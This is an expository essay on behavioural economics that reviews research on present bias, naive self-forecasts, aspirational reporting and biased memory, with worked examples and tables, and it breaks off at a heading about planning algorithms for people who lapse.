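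Fedyk's 2016 draft also describes a survey of 57 students in an accounting course at the University of San Francisco. Each student had until April 2 to choose a public company, download its financial statements and email them to the instructor for approval. Students had a reason to be early, because no two could choose the same company. On the first day of class, in late January, Fedyk asked some students when they would send the email, some when their classmates would, and some both.

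On average, students expected to send it 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to send it 9 days before. They actually sent it 7 days before on average, and 26 percent were late. Of those who made both predictions, 58 percent expected to be earlier than their classmates and 12 percent expected to be later.

The task was so small that misjudging how long the work would take can't explain an error of 15 days. Present bias is a natural explanation, but students may also have expected a quieter semester than they got, or forgotten about the email until the deadline approached. Because the survey was anonymous, it can only compare average forecasts with average behavior and can't show which students were wrong.

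In the tutorial experiment, observers' forecasts were less accurate than people's own. Buehler and colleagues gave each of 123 new students information about one person in the group that had made its predictions without recalling the past, including that person's own forecast. The observers predicted an average of 8.5 days. The people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8, so the observers overestimated the time by slightly more than the others had underestimated it. About half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the people forecasting for themselves. Asking a friend for a forecast may remove the optimism, but the forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

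### Present bias or optimism about free time

A person who correctly estimates how long a task will take can still finish it late, because of present bias or unexpected demands on their time. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tried to separate these two causes in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* by showing people a record of their own delays.

For two weeks, 209 undergraduates divided ten short computer tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening. They chose a division on Monday morning and could revise it that evening before starting work. They could also agree to do extra tasks in return for a higher chance that the morning's choice would take effect. At the start of the second week, a randomly chosen half of the students saw a neutral summary of how they had revised their plans in the first week.

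Suppose the displeasure of an evening rises with the square of the total work done in it. On Monday morning, two people each plan to do five tasks on each of two evenings. The first has a β of 2/3 and no other chores, and does only four tasks on Monday evening. The second has no present bias, but an unexpected chore equivalent to two tasks comes up on Monday. This person also does four tasks that evening, so that each evening has six tasks' worth of work, including the chore.

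Suppose both people now see their records. The person with present bias may lower their β̂ and become willing to pay for commitment, but they will still want in advance to split the tasks five and five, and will still choose to do only four when the evening comes. The optimist learns to expect a chore on Mondays and plans four tasks from the start, so they no longer need to revise the plan.

Breig and colleagues found both responses. Students who did not see the summary deferred, on average, another third of a task in the second week for each task they had deferred in the first. Among students who saw it, that link disappeared, as expected if optimism about free time had caused some of the deferral. Those who had deferred work also became willing to do more extra tasks in exchange for commitment, as expected if they had present bias. Among students who saw the summary and had changed their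 plans in the first week, Breig and colleagues classified 39 percent as optimists, 25 percent as having present bias, 21 percent as both and 15 percent as neither.

Those percentages are rough because they probably describe only about 30 people, each compared with one similar student who saw no summary. About 15 percent of students put work off in the first week and another 15 percent moved it earlier, so the average delay was close to zero. Some of the revisions may have been sensible responses to ordinary changes in a student's day. The test also assumes that the summary makes optimists expect busier Mondays, not a busier week. In the example, an optimist who expected the same chore on both evenings would still plan five tasks for each.

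The students' plans for bedtime were more clearly wrong in one direction. They went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than planned, and the summary, which also reported these errors, reduced the chance of being late by 13 percentage points. So their plans were too optimistic, but students can stay up late because of an immediate temptation or because homework takes longer than expected.

### Why an optimistic estimate might be worth holding

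Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016), in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, suggest that people may hold low estimates because believing that a task will be easy is pleasant, whereas the explanations so far treat a low estimate as a mistake. In their model, people dread future work in proportion to how unpleasant they expect it to be. A low estimate reduces the dread but makes them leave too much of the work for later.

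In a simplified version, someone has 10 hours of work to do over two days, and working h hours in a day causes displeasure of h²/2. On the first day, they do half the work they think there is, and on the second they have to do whatever remains. On the first day they also feel dread equal to a fifth of the displeasure they expect on the second.

| Estimate | Hours on the two days | Displeasure of the work | Dread | Total |
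|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 and 5 | 25.00 | 2.50 | 27.50 |
| 9 hours | 4.5 and 5.5 | 25.25 | 2.03 | 27.28 |
| 8 hours | 4 and 6 | 26.00 | 1.60 | 27.60 |
| 6 hours | 3 and 7 | 29.00 | 0.90 | 29.90 |

The person is best off believing that the work will take about 9.1 hours. A slight underestimate lowers the dread immediately and does little harm to the work schedule, because when the division is nearly even, moving a few minutes from one day to the other makes little difference. With larger underestimates, the harm from dividing the work unevenly soon exceeds the benefit of less dread. An estimate of 6 hours would be better than the correct one only if dread counted for more than half as much as the work.

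Optimism does no harm before the work begins, because nobody is acting on the estimate yet. The model therefore predicts that estimates become more realistic as the work approaches, unless people can set themselves a deadline. The process may be unconscious or a product of evolution, and Brunnermeier and colleagues don't assume that people choose their estimates deliberately.

Brunnermeier and colleagues' model also predicts that paying people for accurate forecasts will make them less optimistic, while paying them to finish quickly will make them more optimistic. They cite earlier experiments that fit these predictions. In the β-δ model, a naive person already estimates the workload correctly, so there is no such error for a payment to change. But Brunnermeier and colleagues also rely on Ariely and Wertenbroch's retracted paper for the prediction that people set themselves weaker deadlines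 than an outsider would.

*Motivated Procrastination* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2024) provides more direct evidence. In three online sessions two weeks apart, 367 people had to complete a tedious transcription job of unknown length. They all got a hint about its length in the first session, but only some got a reminder of the hint in the second. Among people whose hint had been bad news, those who got no reminder put the probability of a light workload about 10 percentage points higher than those who did. After good news, the reminder made no significant difference, so people seem to have forgotten unwelcome hints more quickly than welcome ones.

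Cordes and colleagues then unexpectedly let everyone do some of the work early. A 10-percentage-point rise in the belief that the workload was light led people to do 7 percent less work early. Because people received the hints and reminders at random, the result shows that an optimistic estimate can cause delay even without present bias. It also suggests a link with the memory explanation, though people who simply misremember how long tasks took have no reason to forget bad news more than good.

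### Matching the remedy to the cause

| | Misjudged work | Naivete about present bias | Optimism about free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | More than expected | As expected | As expected |
| Start | As planned | Later than planned | As planned, or later because of other demands |
| Forecasts for others | Should show the same error | Can be more realistic | Can be more realistic |
| Firm outside deadline | May still be late, or have to rush | Often starts in time to meet it | Meets it if other demands can wait |
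| Suitable remedy | Measured times from past tasks | An earlier deadline or an incentive to start | A record of past plans, and spare time |

Outside deadlines help show whether people misjudged how much work a task takes, because a deadline can change when they start but not how many hours the task requires. In another study by Buehler and colleagues, students with outside deadlines had an average of 12.9 days to finish an assignment. They expected to take 5.9 days and reported taking 11.0. Only 39 percent finished by the time they had predicted, but 81 percent met the deadline. If they had badly underestimated the work, more of them should have missed the deadline too, although some may have saved time by doing a worse job. The result doesn't show whether students finished later than predicted because of present bias or because they were busy, since a deadline can also make people cancel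 other plans.

People who misjudge how much time a task needs should have accurate records of how long earlier tasks took. In two experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had taken on an earlier task before they predicted how long they would need to count paper or write an essay. In a third, at places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades, people learned how long a task took others on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. Because people may misremember how long a task took, timing it is more useful than asking them to recall it.

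The late starter in the opening example would learn nothing new from a timer, since they already expected the task to take 10 hours. An earlier outside deadline, or a reward for starting on the 4th, would address the delay directly. But deadlines don't always work on long jobs, as the study-hours experiment by Burger and colleagues showed.

A strict commitment could harm someone who overestimates their free time by making them work on the evening when the car breaks down. They would do better to compare their past plans with what happened and leave some evenings free. Spare time would also help the person who misjudges the work, since they would finish by the 10th if they started three evenings earlier. It would help the late starter only if they didn't also put off the earlier starting date.

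## Whether stated forecasts are beliefs or aspirations

Most estimates of naivete compare what people say they will do with what they later do. Someone who says "I will go to the gym three times a week" and goes once looks naive. But they may have been making a resolution or encouraging themselves, while privately expecting to go about once. Economists use the term "aspirational reporting" for stating as a forecast what one hopes or intends to do rather than what one believes one will do.

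Reporting an aspiration instead of a belief can distort the estimates a good deal. Suppose a laboratory participant with a β of 0.8 plans 40 tasks a week ahead and does 32 on the day. If they privately expect to do 34 but say 38, a researcher will conclude that they anticipate a quarter of their present bias, when they actually anticipate three quarters.

A forecast can also look too high because researchers usually ask for a single number. In the plan for an experiment on effort choices, Coutts and Toussaert (2025) point out that this ignores people's uncertainty. Suppose someone sees a 60 percent chance of going to the gym three times next week and a 40 percent chance of going once. Asked how often they will go, they may give the more likely number, three. People like this go 2.2 times on average, so they seem too optimistic by 0.8 visits even though they know the odds.

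### "I will" as a decision

Philosophers have given another reason to doubt that such statements are forecasts. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick," which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk," which usually expresses an intention. Evidence supports a prediction, while reasons for acting support an intention. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if they don't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did.

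Studies of naivete treat "I will go three times a week" as a prediction, so a person who goes only once a week has proved it wrong. If the statement is closer to an intention, going once shows that the person didn't do what they had decided to do, which may be a lapse but isn't evidence that they misjudged themselves.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that a smoker who resolves to quit can rationally believe they will succeed, even if they know that most people who try to quit fail. Because quitting is up to the smoker, he argues, it is something for them to decide based on their reasons rather than predict from statistics. On this view the smoker sincerely expects to quit, so an economist would be right to call them naive if they relapse because of present bias. Marušić's argument is about whether their belief was unreasonable, which the gap between β̂ and β doesn't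 measure.

One reply is that people can resolve to do something without believing they will. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), describes someone who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but doesn't believe they will, because they know they are absentminded. Anscombe also allowed that a person could be certain they would break down under torture and yet be determined not to. A smoker could likewise resolve to quit and still admit they will probably relapse.

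Present bias also makes it less clear that quitting is up to the person who makes the resolution. In the β-δ model, next Sunday's choice is made by a later self who will weigh the costs differently and is not bound by Wednesday's resolution. Marušić's argument seems to work only if resolutions have some force that the model leaves out.

### Why confidence can be useful

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain where that force might come from. In their theory, people are unsure how much willpower they have and don't fully remember why they acted as they did, so they judge themselves by their past actions. A lapse can therefore make them lose faith in themselves, and the fear of this gives them an extra reason to resist temptation.

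In a simplified version, refusing a dessert means giving up 10 units of pleasure now for 16 units of benefit later. To someone with a β of 0.5, the later benefit is worth only 8, so they eat the dessert. Suppose, though, that eating it would convince them that they can't diet, and they would give up a diet worth another 10 units later if they stuck to it. Someone who thinks they have an 80 percent chance of sticking to it expects 8 more units from the diet. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × (16 + 8) = 12, so they refuse. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent expects only 2 more units. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × (16 + 2) = 9, so they eat the dessert.

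These two people have the same present bias, but the more confident one resists temptation. Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that self-control rises with confidence in one's willpower, even when actual preferences stay the same. They also find that people who are afraid of looking weak to themselves may follow rules too rigidly and become misers or workaholics, and that a period of outside control can leave people less willing to test their willpower later.

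Confidence of this kind is a real belief, so it doesn't explain away measured naivete, but it does give people a reason to avoid sober forecasts about themselves. When Bénabou and Tirole wrote, no study had directly tested whether people keep their personal rules for this reason.

### The trouble with paying for accuracy

Economists usually discourage careless or insincere answers by paying for accurate ones. This is risky when people forecast their own behavior, because the payment also gives them a reason to make the forecast come true.

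The laboratory participant from the earlier example again has a 20-cent wage and rising effort costs. A researcher offers them a bonus, paid later with the wages, for doing exactly the number of tasks they forecast.

| Bonus | Sophisticated person forecasts | Sophisticated person does | Naive person forecasts | Naive person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 1 cent | 33 | 33 | 40 | 32 |
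| 5 cents | 35 | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| 25 cents | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

On the day of the work, doing 40 tasks instead of 32 feels like losing 18 cents, while a 25-cent bonus for matching the forecast feels like gaining 20. A sophisticated person therefore forecasts 40 to make themselves do 40. A naive person forecasts 40 because they expect to do 40, and then does so for the bonus. Both appear to have no present bias, although the bonus is only about 4 percent of the wages for 32 tasks.

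The distortion is limited when bonuses are smaller. Allcott and colleagues credit Augenblick and Rabin with showing this for cases where people choose a continuous amount of work and face no uncertainty. But they warn that this result doesn't apply to a yes-or-no choice that depends partly on chance, such as whether to take out another payday loan.

In such cases, a bonus can make a sophisticated person look naive. Take a borrower with a β of 0.8 who, as in the earlier example, takes out another loan 75 percent of the time and knows it. Suppose a researcher pays them $100 × (1 − error²), where the error is the gap between their stated chance of borrowing and the outcome, which is 1 if they borrow and 0 if they don't. This kind of formula encourages honesty about events that the forecaster can't influence. But a borrower who says 75 percent will get $93.75 if they borrow and $43.75 if they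 don't, so they earn $50 more by borrowing.

If the payment comes when the next loan is due, the best forecast for borrowers to state is about 65 percent, which reduces the extra reward for borrowing to $30. They borrow about 81 percent of the time. They foresee this, but their stated forecast makes them look too optimistic by 16 percentage points.

For this reason, Allcott and colleagues didn't pay borrowers for accuracy, and experimenters who study tedious work have kept their bonuses small. Delayed payment can cause a different problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers events whose timing is uncertain, such as wars and volcanic eruptions. Forecasters who prefer early rewards to late ones can gain by misreporting what they expect, and the study found strong evidence that they respond to this incentive. A student who is paid for an accurate forecast only after finishing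 a thesis might have a similar reason to misreport.

### Asking for the goal and the forecast separately

Researchers can also ask people what they would like to do before asking what they expect to do. Someone who has already stated a goal has less reason to repeat it as a forecast. Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues did this with body weight in *Sophistication about Self-Control* (2021). In 2017 they asked members of a nationally representative German panel for their current weight, their ideal weight in a year's time and the weight they expected to have by then. A year later they asked the panel members for their current weight again. The analysis covers 1,514 people who wanted to lose weight or stay the same.

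Cobb-Clark and colleagues classified about 34 percent of people as time consistent, meaning they expected to reach their ideal weight and came within 2 percent of it. Another 29 percent expected to reach it but didn't, and count as naive. The other 37 percent didn't expect to reach it, and count as at least partly sophisticated. Excluding those who ended up lighter than they predicted, this last group foresaw about two thirds of the gap between their ideal and later weights.

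So at least 37 percent of people distinguished between what they wanted and what they expected. The 29 percent who gave the same number for both may have believed it or only hoped for it.

Some people in the sophisticated group may have been unmotivated. Someone who weighs 84 kilograms might say that 80 would be ideal, decide that dieting isn't worth the trouble, and correctly predict that they will still weigh 84. They have no self-control problem to foresee, but the method counts them as sophisticated.

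Cobb-Clark and colleagues reply that people seem to have considered the difficulty of losing weight when they named an ideal. About 49 percent named a weight above the World Health Organization's normal range, and heavier people tended to name ideals further from the medical one. The sophisticated group was also 12 percentage points more likely than the naive group to have a savings plan with automatic contributions, and 5 points more likely to exercise for their health in a gym or sports club. These differences would be surprising if people in the sophisticated group didn't care much about their weight. But they also scored higher on cognitive tests and had better-educated parents, which might explain some of the difference in saving.

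The time-consistent group is also questionable, because just over 80 percent of its members were already at their ideal weight in 2017. Someone with strong present bias at work but no weight to lose could easily be placed in it. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how common self-control problems are, though they show that many people can state a goal and, in the same interview, predict that they will fall short of it.

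If people state ambitious numbers to motivate themselves, this should sometimes work. Cobb-Clark and colleagues found no sign that it does. In the year after people stated an ideal weight, their weight changed about as much as that of panel members who were never asked for one. Overrating their self-control didn't seem to help people either, though the evidence is only correlational. Naive people had almost half a year less education than the time-consistent group and were less likely to exercise weekly for their health, while sophisticated people did about as well as the time-consistent group.

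### Choices that depend on the forecast

People who don't believe their own forecasts should be reluctant to act on them. Allcott and colleagues used this idea when they offered payday borrowers $100 for staying out of debt. Someone who put their chance of borrowing at 50 percent read that the reward would earn them $50 on average, then chose between the reward and a guaranteed $50. If they privately thought the chance was 70 percent, they would expect only $30 from the reward and have a reason to take the guaranteed money.

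On average, borrowers' forecasts implied they would earn about $50 from the reward, and they valued it at $52. They may have believed their forecasts, or they may have expected to earn less but valued the extra motivation. In the second case, they were even more aware of their present bias than Allcott and colleagues estimated. For example, if they privately expected a 60 percent chance of borrowing with the reward in place, someone who saw no need for motivation would have valued the reward at $35 instead of $40, and the behavior-change premium would be $17 instead of $12.

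Another test is whether people change their forecasts after learning that people usually overestimate their gym attendance. This information is a reason to lower a prediction, but not to make a less ambitious resolution. Members in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues lowered their forecasts after learning it, which suggests that the forecasts were at least partly beliefs.

However, the feedback may also have made members realize that the researchers wanted a realistic prediction. Their stated forecasts would then have fallen, and the measured premium would have risen, even if their beliefs hadn't changed. If so, uninformed members may have been nearly as aware of their present bias as informed ones. But the feedback also reduced demand for commitment contracts, which suggests it changed some members' beliefs and not just their answers.

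### Forecasts by outsiders

An outsider can't make a resolution for someone else, so outsiders' forecasts might seem free of aspiration. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, tested such forecasts on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. They studied 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, for example whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The outcomes happened 45.0 percent of the time, but the final prices implied 49.4 percent. The error was 9.4 percentage points in personal markets with a final price between 20 and 80 percent, and 0.9 points in markets about outside events.

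The users' own bets didn't cause this optimism. Markets in which the user never traded were 5.7 points more optimistic than markets about outside events whose creators never traded. On the first day, other bettors lowered the prices of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the prices of users' own goals by only 0.8 points. They lowered the prices of outcomes the user wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, by 6.4 points.

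People who are only predicting whether someone else will reach a goal can therefore also be too optimistic. They may have wished the user well, or known little about the user beyond the goal. Some of the questions were about things like job offers, so not all of the error concerns present bias. Outsiders also aren't consistently optimistic. In the computer tutorial experiment by Buehler and colleagues, they overestimated how long people would take.

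The markets also show why a bet on oneself is hard to interpret. Users' own trades accounted for 38 percent of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, while creators' trades accounted for 9 percent in markets about outside events. Nearly half of the users' contribution came on the last day. Users may have known more about their progress than anyone else, but they also controlled the outcome and usually reported it. A user who bets early on their own success gives themselves a reason to follow through, like the participant who forecasts 40 tasks to earn a 25-cent bonus.

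### Which findings hold up

Aspirational reporting can't explain evidence that doesn't rely on stated forecasts, such as the months of fees that gym members paid after their last visit, or the penalties that savers in the Philippines chose and then had to pay. It is also unlikely where forecasts were accurate even though people weren't paid to get them right, as with experienced payday borrowers. If those borrowers were stating their hopes, their private beliefs must have been too pessimistic by about as much as they inflated their forecasts. If forecasts are inflated, a positive behavior-change premium is even stronger evidence that people know something about their present bias.

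Estimates of how much present bias people fail to anticipate are less secure. Those for gym members and less experienced payday borrowers rely on forecasts that people were not paid to get right. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that these borrowers may have reported what they hoped to do rather than what they expected to do. Both groups may have been more aware of their present bias than estimated.

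The laboratory results are harder to judge. Fedyk's participants expected other people, but not themselves, to do less work than planned. They may have been naive about themselves and realistic about others. Or they may have stated what they intended to do themselves, but predicted what others would do. Small bonuses for accuracy made little difference to their answers, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but a few cents may not be enough to make someone give up a resolution.

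## Whether people learn from their own lapses

Most people have broken many of their own plans by adulthood, yet gym members and students keep expecting too much of themselves. If each lapse taught people a little about their present bias, few adults would still be naive. People do understand present bias in general, since Fedyk's participants expected others to put off dull work.

### Drawing conclusions from one's own behavior

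People might stay naive because they are bad at drawing conclusions from their own behavior. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested this in *Learning about One's Self* (2022). The detailed figures come from the 2019 draft, which reached the same main conclusions.

Participants in Munich had two online work sessions about a week apart. In each, they could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious task, such as dragging 40 sliders to specified positions. A screen took about three and a half minutes, and the pay fell from €1 a screen for the first five to 2 cents for the last five. A few days before each session, participants chose how many screens to commit to, with a 5 percent chance that the choice would bind them. Those who weren't bound stated the probability that they would complete at least 20 screens. The table covers the 168 people who stayed free to choose.

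| At least 20 screens | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Share who wanted to commit to it | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Average forecast a few days before | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Share who did it | 53.6% | 43.5% |

Participants foresaw part of the drop both times. Before the first session, they had also estimated a 61.4 percent chance that they would complete at least 20 screens in the second. Experiencing the first session therefore reduced the error in their predictions about the second from 18 percentage points to 10.

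To judge whether that was enough, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how informative the first session was about the second. Of the 73 people who completed at least 20 screens in the second session, 90 percent had also done so in the first, compared with 25 percent of the other 95. The likelihood ratio for completing at least 20 screens in the first session is therefore about 3.6. A forecast of 61.4 percent is odds of 1.59 to 1, and multiplying by 3.6 gives about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. For people who completed fewer than 20 screens in the first session, the ratio is 0.13.

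| Result of the first session | Forecast by Bayes' rule | Participants' forecast | Share who completed at least 20 in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 screens | 85.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Fewer than 20 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 9.0% |

Participants revised their forecasts by almost exactly the right amount. They were still too optimistic only because they had started out that way. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that such updating would eliminate naivete in the long run. Half of the participants had a different task in the second session, counting zeros in tables of digits, and they learned about as well as the rest.

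It is less clear what they learned. Someone who finds the sliders duller than expected should lower their forecast even if they learn nothing about their present bias, and fewer people wanted to commit to 20 screens the second time. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann argue that participants learned about their present bias too, because among people who wanted to commit to the same amount, forecasts tracked actual work more closely before the second session. But participants worked less on average in the second session, so the last forecast before each session was about 10 points too high both times.

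Participants also underestimated how much they would learn. At the start, they gave probabilities for every combination of results in the two sessions, which showed what they expected to believe after a poor first session. Those who then had a poor first session had initially put their chance of a productive second session at 37 percent on average. Their initial answers implied that this estimate would fall to 30 percent after a poor first session, but it fell to 18 percent.

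People who expect to learn little from trying something have little reason to try it before committing. A new gym member who overestimates their attendance, but knows they might be wrong, could buy a ten-visit pass first and see how often they go. Failing to treat today's choice as evidence about later ones would also weaken the personal rules that Bénabou and Tirole describe, since people would then have no reason to fear what a lapse reveals.

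### Remembering visits and forgetting absences

The participants in Munich made their second forecast two days after the first session, so they hardly had time to forget it. In *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) studied memory over a longer period, using answers from the gym members in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues. The members had belonged to the gym for an average of 1,001 days. They recalled going on 32 percent of the past 100 days, while the records showed 23 percent. Just over a third were within five percentage points of their recorded rate, and nine in ten of the others guessed too high.

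People could overestimate their past visits because they remember visits better than absences, or because they forget both equally often and assume that they went on many of the forgotten days. To separate the two explanations, Sial and colleagues compared members who had gone often with members who had gone rarely. Each additional real visit raised the number people reported by almost exactly one. If members had forgotten half of their visits, the number would have risen by only about half a visit, so they seem to have remembered most of them. But they overestimated too much to have remembered nearly all their absences. By these estimates, members remembered at most about 80 percent of their absences, and were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a visit than an absence.

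The table divides members by whether they overestimated their past attendance by more or less than the median.

| | Smaller memory error | Larger memory error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| β̂ | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Share of present bias anticipated | 47% | 25% |
| Would pay for one more visit by their future self | $2.53 | $0.97 |

The group that remembered its past attendance less accurately had the same present bias as the other group but knew less about it. For every 10 points by which members overestimated their past attendance, they overestimated their future attendance by another 3 points. The gap between how often they wanted to go and how often they expected to go, which averaged 12 points, also shrank by 0.7 points. Optimism about free time could explain the worse forecasts, but not why these members would pay less for motivation to go.

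Lopsided memory can sustain a false belief indefinitely. Suppose someone goes to the gym on 25 of every 100 days and remembers every visit but only half of the absences. On average, they remember 25 visits and 37.5 absences, so visits make up 40 percent of the days they remember. If they assume the forgotten days were similar, they will conclude that they go on 40 of every 100 days.

Nothing in their memory contradicts this belief, because a person who really went on 40 days and forgot days at random would also remember 25 visits and 37.5 absences. More years of experience add memories in the same proportions, so they don't correct the belief. The person would abandon it if they realized that absences are easier to forget, since they would then count most of the forgotten days as absences.

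People may well forget their own lapses without realizing it. In experiments with 500 people, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026, *‘I would not have done that’*) found that participants selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes and didn't detect this through introspection. When participants reconstructed a past decision, they relied partly on what they believed they would have decided. A flattering view of oneself can therefore distort memory, and distorted memory can also produce a flattering view. Sial and colleagues warn that their results don't show which came first.

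People may also forget what they would rather not know. Sial and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of this in another version of their abstract. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between earlier and later rewards. Those with present bias remembered their choices less accurately than the other participants did. According to Corvinus University, they remembered themselves as more willing to wait than they had been.

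Memory probably explains only part of the gym members' naivete. Members who received no payment expected to go on 41 percent of days and went on 26 percent. Members remembered going on 32 percent of days on average, so if the unpaid members had predicted that figure, their error would have been about 6 points instead of 15. Showing members a graph of their real attendance, which should have corrected faulty memories, also did not change their forecasts, even among those with the largest memory errors.

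### Blaming something other than willpower

A person who remembers every lapse can still misunderstand why it happened. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model someone who remembers what they did but not exactly why, and who never revises their β̂. When they smoke more than they expected, they conclude that smoking must be more enjoyable than they thought.

Ignoring physical addiction, suppose the first cigarette of an average day brings a smoker 20 units of pleasure, the second 19, and so on, and each causes 10 units of harm later. The smoker's β is 0.6 but their β̂ is 0.8, so they give the harm of each cigarette a weight of 6 units but think they give it 8. They smoke until the pleasure of the next cigarette falls to 6 units. They judge the day's pleasure half by how smoking feels that day and half by what they believe about smoking in general.

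| Stage | Believed pleasure of the first cigarette | Cigarettes predicted | Cigarettes smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| After one revision | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| After two revisions | 23 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Eventually | 24 | 16 | 16 |

To explain smoking 14 cigarettes while giving the harm a weight of 8, they have to believe that the first cigarette brings 22 units of pleasure. That belief makes smoking more attractive, so they smoke 15 and have to revise the belief again. They end up smoking 16, while a sophisticated smoker with the same β would smoke 14. Smoking 10 would be best by the long-run criterion.

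In the general formula, the person eventually overestimates the pleasure by

(β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l)

where κ is the later harm of each cigarette and l is the weight on general beliefs. Here that is 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4.

This smoker now predicts their own smoking perfectly and still doesn't know their β. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication. A researcher who measures awareness by checking forecasts against behavior would mistake it for real sophistication, but a change in incentives reveals the difference. If the harm of each cigarette rises from 10 to 15, the smoker expects to cut down by four cigarettes a day but at first cuts down by only three. They explain the shortfall by deciding that smoking is even more enjoyable than they thought, and eventually go back up to 14 a day, only two fewer than before the change.

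Heidhues and colleagues see the same pattern in experienced payday borrowers, who predicted their borrowing accurately but greatly overestimated how they would respond to a $100 reward. On this account, those borrowers had learned to expect tight months but not their own impatience. The evidence is suggestive at best, because inexperienced borrowers overestimated the reward's effect just as much, and the survey compared different people instead of following the same ones as they gained experience.

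Heidhues and colleagues cite surveys in which smokers were more likely than former smokers to think that smoking helps people relax or concentrate, and that other activities are just as risky. The two beliefs have no logical connection, but people who held one tended to hold the other, as they would if they used both to explain why they smoked. However, people who enjoy smoking more are also less likely to quit, which could account for some of the difference between smokers and former smokers.

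The model also implies that lessons don't carry over to new situations. A dieter, for example, concludes that the cravings on this particular diet were too strong, then starts the next diet with the same confidence. The Munich experiment, where learning carried over to a different task, does not necessarily contradict this, because both tasks were tedious screen work for the same pay. A participant who had merely decided that such work was unpleasant would have lowered their forecast for either one.

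Misreading the reasons for a lapse can occasionally help. Someone who keeps putting off work may conclude that they are usually very busy. On an ordinary day, they then think they have more time than usual and get more done. Heidhues and colleagues show that this could, in special cases, cancel out the present bias completely. 190researchblog, in *self delusion*, describes field evidence from Bönisch and colleagues that people facing a university exam overestimate the benefits of studying, which may also motivate them to study.

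Heidhues and colleagues assume, without explaining why, that people never question their willpower. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann describe a 2018 model by Hestermann and Le Yaouanq in which people do. For example, someone who blames a demanding job for their lack of exercise changes jobs, still doesn't exercise, and realizes that the job wasn't the problem. Excuses can keep people naive or eventually lead them to see their naivete, depending on whether they ever consider that their willpower might be weak.

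### Commitment and missing evidence

People can learn from their lapses only if they are free to lapse. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann cite a model from Nageeb Ali's *Learning Self-Control* (2011), in which naive people see no need to bind themselves and so keep encountering evidence of their present bias. Commitment prevents people from getting that evidence. Someone who overestimates their present bias, believing their β is 0.5 when it is 0.9, might have their savings locked away every payday and never find out that they would have left most of the money alone.

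Commitment therefore does more to preserve excessive pessimism than optimism. This makes lasting naivete harder to explain, because people who overrate their self-control are most exposed to their own failures. Naivete can still last when learning takes effort. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann mention work by Christensen and Murooka showing that naive people may put off such learning forever, as when someone keeps meaning to start a spending diary.

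### Conditions that favor learning

Self-knowledge seems to depend on context and can change, according to a review of research on personality and passing states, described in the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026).

Even people who reason well need repeated experience to learn from their lapses, because one experience only partly corrects an optimistic initial belief. They also need a record of what they did, or they may forget their failures faster than their successes. High stakes give them a reason to pay attention. Stable circumstances make past behavior a good guide to future behavior and leave fewer excuses for lapses. The table compares these conditions with some of the settings researchers have studied.

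| Setting | Repetition | Record | Stakes each time | Circumstances | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced payday borrowers | Most paydays | A charge for every loan | About $50 | Similar | Right on average |
| Phone users | Daily | Researchers' reminders of recent use | Small | Similar | About 4% too low |
| Gym members | Weekly | Kept by the gym | Small | Fairly stable | About 60% too high |
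| Students' bedtimes | Nightly | Mostly memory | Small | Variable | 38 minutes too early |
| Honors theses | Once | A submission date | Large | New | About 22 days too early |

Repetition isn't enough for people to learn from their lapses, as the gym members and the students' bedtimes show. Stakes don't explain the pattern well either, since phone users predicted accurately with little at stake. In the model by Heidhues and colleagues, high stakes can make self-knowledge worse, because a greater harm (κ) makes each lapse more surprising and requires a bigger false belief to explain it. Stable circumstances help people predict what they will do, but they also make apparent sophistication hardest to detect.

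Records are the easiest condition to change. Bakó, in comments published by Corvinus University, suggests decision logs, reminders and feedback. The contents of the record probably matter. The graph that did not change gym members' forecasts showed only their visits. The summary that Breig and colleagues gave students showed both their plans and what they had done, and it changed their later behavior. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but people who see only their visits can still think that next month will be different. If they also saw their past forecasts, they would be reminded that they had thought so before.

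## Algorithms and AI assistants that plan for people who lapse

A teacher or software can use a record of someone's lapses to draw up a better plan for them, rather than just showing them the record. That requires predicting what the person will do at each stage of the plan. Computer scientists have built a model for this using the same β that economists use.

### A walker who re-plans at every step

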